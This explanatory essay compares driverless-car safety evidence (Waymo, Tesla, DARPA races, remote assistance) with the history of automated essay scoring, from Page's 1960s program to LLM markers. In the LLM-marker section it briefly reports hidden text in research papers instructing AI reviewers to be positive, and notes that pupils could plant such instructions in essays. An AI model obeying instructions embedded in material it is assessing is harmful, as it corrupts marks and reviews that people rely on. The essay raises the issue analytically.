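*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gives examples of the levels of automation. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, which are available to ordinary buyers, are Level 2. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that private owners use under supervision is also Level 2, despite its name. Level 3 cars are very rare, Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

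A higher level does not mean better driving. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace with nobody in charge is Level 4, while a car that crosses a country with a few corrections from its driver is Level 2. The level has to be read alongside the system's operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for, to judge how hard the driving is.

Waymo's domain in California has legal as well as technical limits. The state's motor vehicle department approves the area, and a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) covers the passenger safety plan for the latest expansion. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18, though the company said it would open the new territory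 gradually. The domain also shrank for a time when Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026. It began returning them at the end of July, more than two months later.

SAE's standard distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless car in a situation it can't resolve, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, a person operates the steering and brakes. That person is the driver, so the car isn't driving itself at that moment.

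### From a cross-country trip to mock traffic

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that did 98.2% of the steering. A program found the lane in a camera image and turned the wheel to follow it. The two men worked the accelerator and brake, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. On today's scale, the minivan was at Level 1. The trip showed that a computer could follow a road by sight over a very long distance, but staying in lane on a motorway takes little skill.

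In March 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a race for vehicles with no people aboard. It offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could most quickly complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 starters finished, and the best covered less than eight miles before getting stuck. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

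The desert races tested whether a machine could find drivable ground and follow a route DARPA supplied as a list of coordinates, with no traffic. DARPA's third event, in November 2007, used the streets of a closed air force base in California. There, 11 robots had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and obey traffic law alongside each other and human-driven cars. Six finished the course of roughly 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's entry came first. The streets still had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

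The races showed that a car could drive for hours with nobody aboard. They were also unusually clear milestones, because DARPA set the course and rules in advance and anyone could see who had finished. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from the winning teams. According to IIHS, the project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That was 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon minivan and 13 years after the race on mock streets.

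### Why a demonstration is so far from a service

A demonstration only has to work once, usually with a person ready to step in, while a taxi service has to work on every trip with nobody in the driver's seat.

The evidence needed for deaths is easy to calculate. According to Waymo's safety data page, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. There were about 39,200 fatal crashes that year, or one for every 82 million miles. But crashes often involve more than one vehicle, and Waymo warns against comparing crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for a fleet. Fatal crashes involve about one and a half vehicles on average, so a vehicle is in a fatal crash about once every 54 million miles.

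If a new system has exactly this rate, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash is *e*<sup>−*n*/54 million</sup>. To conclude with 95% confidence that the system is at least as safe as people, an observer needs a record that a system no safer than people would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving. That takes about 3 × 54 million, or roughly 160 million miles without a fatal crash. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than seven years to cover that distance. The best-known calculation of this kind, made in 2016 by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, gave 275 million miles because it counted deaths per mile without the adjustment for vehicles.

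A demonstration drive is far too short to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. A car a thousand times as deadly, with a fatal crash every 54,000 miles on average, would still have about a 95% chance of getting from Pittsburgh to San Diego without one, and a 99.9% chance on a 60-mile course.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision team for about five years, describes the same difficulty as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each nine takes about as much work as the one before, and that Tesla got through two or three while he was there. He also recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier.

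Measured by fatal crashes per mile, human drivers have between seven and eight nines. A car that makes a potentially fatal mistake every ten miles has one. On Karpathy's account, its makers have done roughly an eighth of the work, though the car may look impressive on a short ride. At his pace of two or three nines every five years, the other seven would take between 12 and 18 years, roughly in line with the 11 years between the start of Google's project and its public service in Phoenix. The match is loose, since most mistakes don't kill anyone and Karpathy was not counting fatal crashes.

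Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer and therefore ten times harder to find by driving around, so it isn't obvious why the work per nine should stay constant. Developers make up for this with simulation and larger fleets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, puts Waymo's driverless distance in Phoenix at 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo would have met a once-in-a-million-miles event about once every 13 years at the 2020 rate, and once every two or three weeks at the 2024 rate.

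### How the cars work

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights, radar measures speed and works through fog, and lidar gives the shape of nearby objects even in the dark. In *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, Boshouwers contrasts this with Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, which Elon Musk defends as cheaper. Low sun or fog can spoil a camera's images, and Tesla's cars have no radar or lidar to fall back on.

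Waymo prepares a detailed map of each area, showing lanes, kerbs, crossings and signals. The car finds its exact position by matching its sensor readings to the map. Neural networks trained on recorded driving then identify other road users and predict where each will go, and further software plans a path and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. The sequence repeats many times a second. Developers are increasingly training larger networks to do several of these stages together. Some of these networks are based on general-purpose models of language and images.

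### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo offers rides to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026), a blog post from the same week, counts 13 metropolitan areas. The service covers only parts of these places. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was adding that much coverage within a single week.

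California publishes ride counts, and Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026. That is about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides fell by 3% from the second quarter to the third, while the cars were gradually returning to the freeways. Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in the state that quarter.

China has services on a similar scale. Baidu's Apollo Go said it was giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers without a driver. The Chinese operators publish much less about crashes and distances than Waymo does, so their ride counts show that such a service is possible in a second country but are little evidence of how safely it runs.

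Tesla started taxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles. By the same account, human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or an estimated one every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. By the second figure, Tesla's cars would be crashing about four times as often as human drivers.

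This comparison contains the mistake that Waymo warns about on its page, because the human figure counts crashes while the Tesla figure counts Tesla vehicles in crashes. If we count vehicles for human drivers too, they have one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles, or about one every 120,000 with the same allowance for unreported crashes. Tesla's rate is then roughly twice the human rate. With only nine Tesla crashes, chance alone could explain much of that difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 120,000. But the employees in the cars presumably prevented some crashes. The figures don't support a claim that Tesla's cars were as safe as human drivers in 2025, but they can't establish how much worse the cars were.

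Tesla has since removed the employees from some cars. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Even if "notable" covered every crash that people would report to the police, the calculation used above for deaths shows that 380,000 miles without a crash would only rule out a rate worse than one crash in about 127,000 miles. A typical American vehicle goes more than twice that far between police-reported crashes.

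In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a vehicle it designed as a driverless taxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in two months. The crashes may be less serious than that total suggests. According to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, four of the eight happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

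### Whether driverless taxis crash less than people

Waymo is the only American operator with enough mileage and published data for a serious comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas the company analyses. Its web page compares them with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
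|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo takes its own numbers from the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and the human numbers from police records. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

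Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Empty cars are another possible source of bias, since a crash injures fewer people when nobody is in the car. Waymo replies that its measures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not a car is empty. The table shows about as large a reduction in airbag crashes as in injuries, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

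A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) applied the same methods to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of the paper gives reductions of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% in injury crashes at intersections. The figures on Waymo's current page, which covers nearly five times the distance, are very close to these. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's page lists 88 of them where human drivers would have had 169, and they make up almost half of the injury crashes its cars were in.

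IIHS did its study independently of Waymo, though it had to use the company's mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that operators had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, events that weren't crashes, and crashes that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes passed this test, as companies had to report almost any contact until 2025.

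Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its injury rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The results varied widely by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The San Francisco result may be weaker partly because IIHS compared Waymo's cars, which drove in the crowded city, with drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs. Judging which crashes people would report is also subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The study had not been peer reviewed when IIHS released it as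 a preprint in July 2026.

Both comparisons are with the average of all drivers, which is a lower standard than a sober adult who is paying attention. They also leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's data come from streets the company had mapped in advance.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The 271 million miles would be enough if there had been no fatal crashes, since that threshold is 160 million, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 260 million miles, and with two, to about 340 million. The right comparison would also use the death rate on the streets where the cars drive, not the national rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to reach a conclusion about deaths.

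### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken this rule, which learner drivers know. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 cases in Austin by late January 2026 and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Both school districts asked Waymo not to run its cars while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused the Austin request, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

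Waymo said it had corrected the software on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall the next month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the agency's filing. The public version of the filing does not give the total, and the fleet was growing, so the share alone doesn't show whether the cars got worse or better per mile. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

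Waymo also points out that none of the Austin incidents led to a collision. This is true, so the crash comparisons don't include these violations. A car can have an excellent crash record and still make mistakes that would fail a person on a driving test. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses every week, so these are not rare events. Because every car runs the same software, a mistake like this can recur across the whole fleet, although a successful correction also reaches every car.

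### Trucks

Driverless trucks are much less common than driverless taxis. Aurora, the best-known American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty cab in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora launched a new model in July 2026, and that its manufacturing partner aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by December.

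By early December, Aurora had built or was running just over 20 driverless trucks, according to AktienCheck's *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German investor page. It planned to add 20 a week and had a non-binding agreement with one haulier for up to 500. Its target for 2030 is 30,000 trucks. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that the founder of Kodiak, another developer, is giving priority to highway driving. It also covers a new service in Texas from Volvo and its partners.

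Self-driving trucks are behind self-driving taxis, even though motorways have no pedestrians and few junctions. A loaded truck takes far longer to stop, so its sensors have to recognise obstacles from much further away, and pulling over on a motorway is riskier than in a side street. Small fleets also collect evidence slowly. Twenty trucks that each covered 1,000 miles a day would need about 22 years to drive 160 million miles.

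The 2016 survey also asked about the truck driver's whole job, and driving is only part of it. When a truck breaks down, the driver has to get out and place warning triangles on the road. Aurora's trucks can't do this, so federal regulators gave the company a five-year exemption that lets it use warning lights on the cab instead. The exemption is a sensible way to move freight without a driver, but it doesn't make the trucks any better at the driver's job.

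### Whether remote help means the task is not yet done

Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 where Waymo's remote staff helped a car. That is about four per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

People who say the task is done have a good argument based on timing. Serious crashes develop in a second or two, too quickly for a car to ask an office in another state for help and wait for an answer. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a car braked without human help when a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle. By Waymo's account, it slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. The low crash rates must therefore come mostly from the cars' own driving. Waymo adds that an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice,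 and that its cars are autonomous by the industry's definition. SAE's standard supports the claim of autonomy, because a Level 4 car may receive advice as long as it does the driving.

Skeptics can argue that the requests for help come in exactly the situations that matter. If a car handles the routine miles and passes the puzzling moments to a person, its record is little evidence of whether it could have resolved them alone. The survey's standard for truck drivers was "unaided machines", and a machine that gets help every 200 miles doesn't meet it. In Karpathy's terms, a car that needs help that often has between two and three nines of independence, however many nines of safety it has.

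An incident from the school-bus investigation supports both sides. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals", according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The car had stopped correctly before the worker gave it a wrong answer. But it had needed help with a question that most seven-year-olds could answer, and it could not detect the worker's error.

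The requests can also come all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco while hundreds of Waymo's cars were driving there. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. The power cut made driving harder for people too, but Waymo's cars all relied on the same staff, who could not keep up with the number of requests that evening. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

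Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely, including one in which the employee drove over a kerb and into a metal fence. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash data and argues that they undermine the company's claim to have reached Level 4. They would if the cars can't operate without someone ready to take the wheel, but not if the operators only move cars that have already come to a safe stop.

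Which side is right depends on what the milestone is for. For a passenger or a city council, the task is done where the service runs, because the cars carry people without a driver and injure fewer of them. The achievement is harder to assess as evidence about machine intelligence, because nobody outside the company knows what most of the 161,824 stops were about. The staff's help takes little away from the achievement if they were mainly confirming what the car had already worked out, but if they were explaining scenes that the software could not interpret, much of the intelligence was theirs. A breakdown of the requests by type, with the share in which the car's first guess was right, would largely settle the question.

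### Driving anywhere

On its page, Waymo addresses whether its cars can handle everything that human drivers meet in a lifetime. The company says that its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly meets events that one person rarely sees, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars could not cope. This is a good reply for the streets where the cars drive, but it doesn't extend to other places. For example, the five areas behind the crash data get almost no snow, so the data don't show how well the cars drive on it. Waymo will soon have some data on driving in snow from Denver, where it opened in September.

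Waymo's fairly quick expansion from five areas to 13 or 14 is indirect evidence that most of its software's driving skill transfers from one American city to another. If the software had to learn each city almost from the beginning, the expansion would have been very slow. But Waymo still prepares for each new city by mapping the streets, testing the cars and asking for permission before it opens, so the expansion doesn't test Level 5 driving.

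## Marking essays by machine

By 1966 a computer program could give school essays roughly the marks that teachers gave them. A teacher who marks an essay follows the argument, weighs the evidence and notices when the pupil is bluffing, which seems to take at least as much understanding as writing the essay. Automated essay scoring worked this early because the program skipped most of what teachers do when they read.

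### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and described it in a 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. He used the word "trin" (from "intrinsic") for a quality that human judges care about for its own sake, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" was something a computer could measure that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Computers could not usually measure trins directly, so Page tried to predict the marks teachers would give, without much concern for how teachers arrived at them.

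1. At least four teachers, working independently, judged the overall quality of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12.
2. Page's team thought of features that might go with high marks and that a computer could count. They used 30, including the number of commas and the average length of words.
3. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer counted the features in each essay.
4. A multiple regression, a standard statistical procedure, found the weights that brought the weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the teachers' marks.

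To mark a new essay, the program only had to count the features, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>30</sub>, and apply the weights, *b*<sub>0</sub> to *b*<sub>30</sub>:

mark = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>30</sub>*x*<sub>30</sub>

Variation in word length and average word length correlated most strongly with high marks, at 0.53 and 0.51. A correlation of 1 would mean that marks rose in perfect step with the feature, and 0 that there was no relation. The number of words had a correlation of 0.32. Spelling mistakes correlated less strongly with marks than commas did. All 30 features together had a correlation of 0.71 and accounted for about half of the variation in marks.

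For a stricter test, Page took weights from 138 essays and used them to mark 138 others by different students. Under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", he printed the correlations between five judges, of whom four were teachers and one was the computer. The correlations between pairs of judges ran from 0.44 to 0.61, and each judge's average correlation with the other four was between 0.50 and 0.57. The computer therefore agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other. This was a modest standard, because two sets of marks that correlate at 0.5 share only a quarter of their variation.

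Critics told Page that a computer might be able to grade grammar but not originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 features predicted the creativity ratings (correlation 0.71) slightly better than the mechanics ratings (0.69). Page took this as a success for the program, but none of the features measured originality. Pupils with original ideas may also have used longer words, or long words may have impressed the teachers, and the correlations can't show which.

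Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored the order of words, and that shuffling an essay's sentences would leave nearly all the features unchanged. He wrote that good translation apparently needs a fair portion of a person's ability with language, while essay grading "may use only a fraction of it". He also sketched a more complete grader that would parse sentences, work out what pronouns referred to and compare an essay's content with a model answer. He had something like this in mind for history essays, where the facts matter, but its most important parts did not yet work.

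Education Week (1995) reported that Page had fitted a newer version of his approach to 1,014 of 1,314 essays from a licensing examination for teachers. It still relied on proxes, including length.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers now usually measure agreement between markers with quadratic weighted kappa. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement by chance. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes to this:

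kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for the same essay) ÷ (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

Suppose a teacher and three programs mark ten essays on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Marker | Marks for the ten essays | Exact matches with teacher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | – | – |
| Program A | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 6 | 0.81 |
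| Program B | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 8 | 0.62 |
| Program C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Program A is one point out on four of the ten essays, so its average squared difference is 0.4. Pairing each of the teacher's marks with each of A's gives 100 pairs, with an average squared difference of 2.1. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/2.1, or 0.81. Program B matches the teacher more often but scores lower, because it is two points out on two essays and squaring makes each of those errors count four times as much as a one-point error. Program C gives every essay a 3, so its kappa is 0 even though it is within one point of the teacher on eight essays. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testers generally accept a kappa above 0.70 and regard one above 0.80 as strong.

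Human inconsistency limits how high kappa can go, and *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses classical test theory to calculate such limits. In this theory, each mark is a true score plus random error, and the true score is just the average mark that many human markers would give. If two equally reliable teachers correlate at 0.70, a marker who always gave the true score would correlate with either of them at √0.70, or about 0.84. A program can therefore agree with a teacher more closely than a second teacher does, simply because its marks contain less random error.

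### The 2012 competition

The best-known claim that machines had caught up with human markers came from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, which the Hewlett Foundation funded in 2012. Nine companies first ran their programs on eight sets of essays from six American states. The sets contained 22,029 essays, and the test used 4,343 that the programs had not seen. A public contest with $100,000 in prizes followed. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that the companies' programs gave scores similar to those of human markers. Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning* (2012) quoted Shermis as saying that they "did as well or better than the human graders". His later article, *State-Of-The-Art Automated Essay Scoring* (2014), made the more measured claim that the programs did well on five of seven measures and came close to human performance on the other two.

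Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disputed the claim. The table shows kappa values from Shermis and Hamner's study, as cited in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024). Set 2 appears twice because its essays received separate marks for content and for grammar.

| Essay set | Mark the programs had to match | Two humans with each other | Median program |
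|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both humans combined | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, content | First human only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar | First human only | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of two humans | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of two humans | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of two humans | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of two humans | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Both humans combined | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Both humans combined, sometimes with a third | 0.61 | 0.68 |

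The median program beat the humans on five of the nine rows, but Perelman objected that the comparison was unfair. The study compared each human's marks with the other human's, but compared each program's marks with an official mark derived from the two human marks. Where the official mark was the higher of the two human marks, a program could do better by rounding up borderline marks, which a human marker who didn't know the rule could not do.

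Combining two human marks also raises the programs' measured agreement, because some of the humans' errors cancel out. If two humans' marks correlate at *r*, classical test theory predicts that a program exactly as good as one of them will correlate with their combined mark at *r*√(2/(1 + *r*)). For sets 1, 7 and 8, this gives about 0.78, 0.78 and 0.68, almost exactly what the median program achieved. The estimate is rough, since kappa is not quite a correlation, but it suggests that the typical program was about as good as one human marker on these sets.

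Set 2 allows a direct comparison because the second human and the programs were all measured against the first human. For content, the second human reached 0.80 and the best program 0.74. Perelman also points out that the study reported no tests of statistical significance, and Shermis told a journalist in 2013 that the companies had made leaving them out a condition of taking part.

Perelman is right that the results don't show that the programs matched human markers overall. But even in his preferred comparison, the best program was only 0.06 below a human, which is remarkable for software that could not explain what an essay was about.

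His other main objection was that much of the test did not measure writing. In five of the eight sets, the average response was between 99 and 173 words long, about a paragraph. Four sets tested whether pupils had understood a text. In one, pupils wrote about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and markers had a list of acceptable answers, such as violent air currents and flammable gases. Perelman, whose only programming class was in 1967, thought he could write a program that marked such answers well by searching for key words and phrases. The organisers had also removed the paragraph breaks, so even the longer essays did not test whether a program could judge how a writer had divided up an argument.

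### Essays that mean nothing

In 2014 Perelman and three students at MIT and Harvard built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense. *BABEL Generator* gives a sample that includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The group submitted the program's essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) program e-rater marks the practice essays on a scale from 1 to 6.

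Of the 38 scored essays, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. The website's automatic comments praised some for taking "a clear and insightful position". Length seems to have helped a lot. Every essay with a 6 had at least 896 words, while four of the five essays under 600 words got a 4. Other companies' programs also gave high marks to nonsense. Education Week (2014) describes a demonstration in which one such essay scored 5.4 out of 6, putting it in the 90th percentile.

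The test makers' reply, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. The researchers generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. E-rater adds up weighted features such as sentence variety, rare vocabulary and freedom from grammatical errors, and the nonsense essays had enough of these to score well, much as they would have with Page's program.

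Cahill and colleagues added that in important exams such as the GRE, a human also reads the essay. If e-rater's mark is far from the human's, a second human reads the essay and the examiners usually discard e-rater's mark. Cahill and colleagues also built a detector that separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without a mistake. Out of 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than a hundred, nearly all of which human markers had scored 0 or 1 or judged impossible to score.

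In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) replied that the detector solved a nonexistent problem, since no student can run the generator in an exam hall. Students can, however, learn long words and pad their paragraphs. An earlier ETS study suggests that vocabulary alone has a limited effect on scores. When researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer ones, between 80% and 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

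E-rater's marks also differed from human markers' on real candidates' essays. It gave GRE essays from mainland China over half a point more, on average, than human markers did, and ETS researchers suggested that some candidates were reciting passages they had memorised in coaching schools. A human marker might notice that such a passage was slightly off the subject, but e-rater would give it credit for grammar and structure. E-rater also gave African American candidates lower marks than human markers did. The detector addresses neither problem. Cahill and colleagues say that a mixture of sense and nonsense may be harder to detect than pure nonsense, and that developers need measures of whether an essay's meaning is coherent.

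### Language models as markers

A large language model can mark an essay without anyone choosing features for it. Developers can train it on essays that humans have marked, or give it the essay and the marking scheme and ask for a mark. Training has tended to work better. By the early 2020s, models trained on essays from the 2012 competition reached an average kappa of about 0.79. When Watheq Mansour and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 to mark essays from the same collection in 2024, without training them for the task, the best averages were about 0.6.

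Those models are now old, but there is still no single figure for how well language models agree with human markers. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so a university can't rely on another university's results. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on school-leaving essays and gave them different marked examples. Llama 3.3 had the highest kappa for content, structure, language and style. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled 890 kappa values from studies of short answers written by children and found the results disappointing. Short answers should be easier to mark than essays because there is less to follow.

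Language models have biases of their own. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark about 13,000 American school essays on a six-point scale. Its marks were about 0.9 points lower than the human ones on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. An exam board can correct for the overall severity by adding a constant to every mark, but this would not change the difference between groups.

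An essay can also contain instructions to the model that marks it. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden text instructing AI reviewers to be positive. A pupil who types an essay could try the same thing, which takes no skill, unlike imitating BABEL's long words.

Exam bodies differ in how far they trust machines. The Duolingo English Test relies mainly on automated scoring. Texas has used a program to mark most written answers in its state school tests since December 2023, and humans re-mark about a quarter of them. The program learns from answers that humans have marked and is not a chatbot. Australia planned to have machines mark the writing in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after public criticism.

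England does not allow AI to be the sole marker. Ian Bauckham, who heads the exam regulator Ofqual, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not ready for this because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He accepted that it could help to check human examiners, for example by finding unexpected patterns in their marks. In a speech that July, he said AI was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). A higher kappa would address his concern about mistakes, but marks would still be hard to challenge. A pupil who appeals is entitled to a reason, and a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the mark.

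### Agreement and understanding

Page's program agreed with teachers about as well as they agreed with each other, so this level of agreement doesn't require understanding. Such agreement is very weak evidence that a system is generally intelligent, because a narrow system is almost as likely to achieve it as a general one.

Page's result may have depended more on how predictable the marks were than on what the computer could do. Pupils who argue well also tend to have large vocabularies and write at length, so a single overall mark is fairly predictable from features that have nothing to do with the argument. A high kappa on ordinary essays therefore can't show whether a marker followed the argument or counted the commas. Researchers could test this by spoiling a good essay without changing its length or vocabulary much, for example by reversing its conclusion, putting its paragraphs in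 the wrong order or replacing its facts with false ones. A marker that understood the essay should then give it a lower mark, whereas Page's program would have given it nearly the same one.

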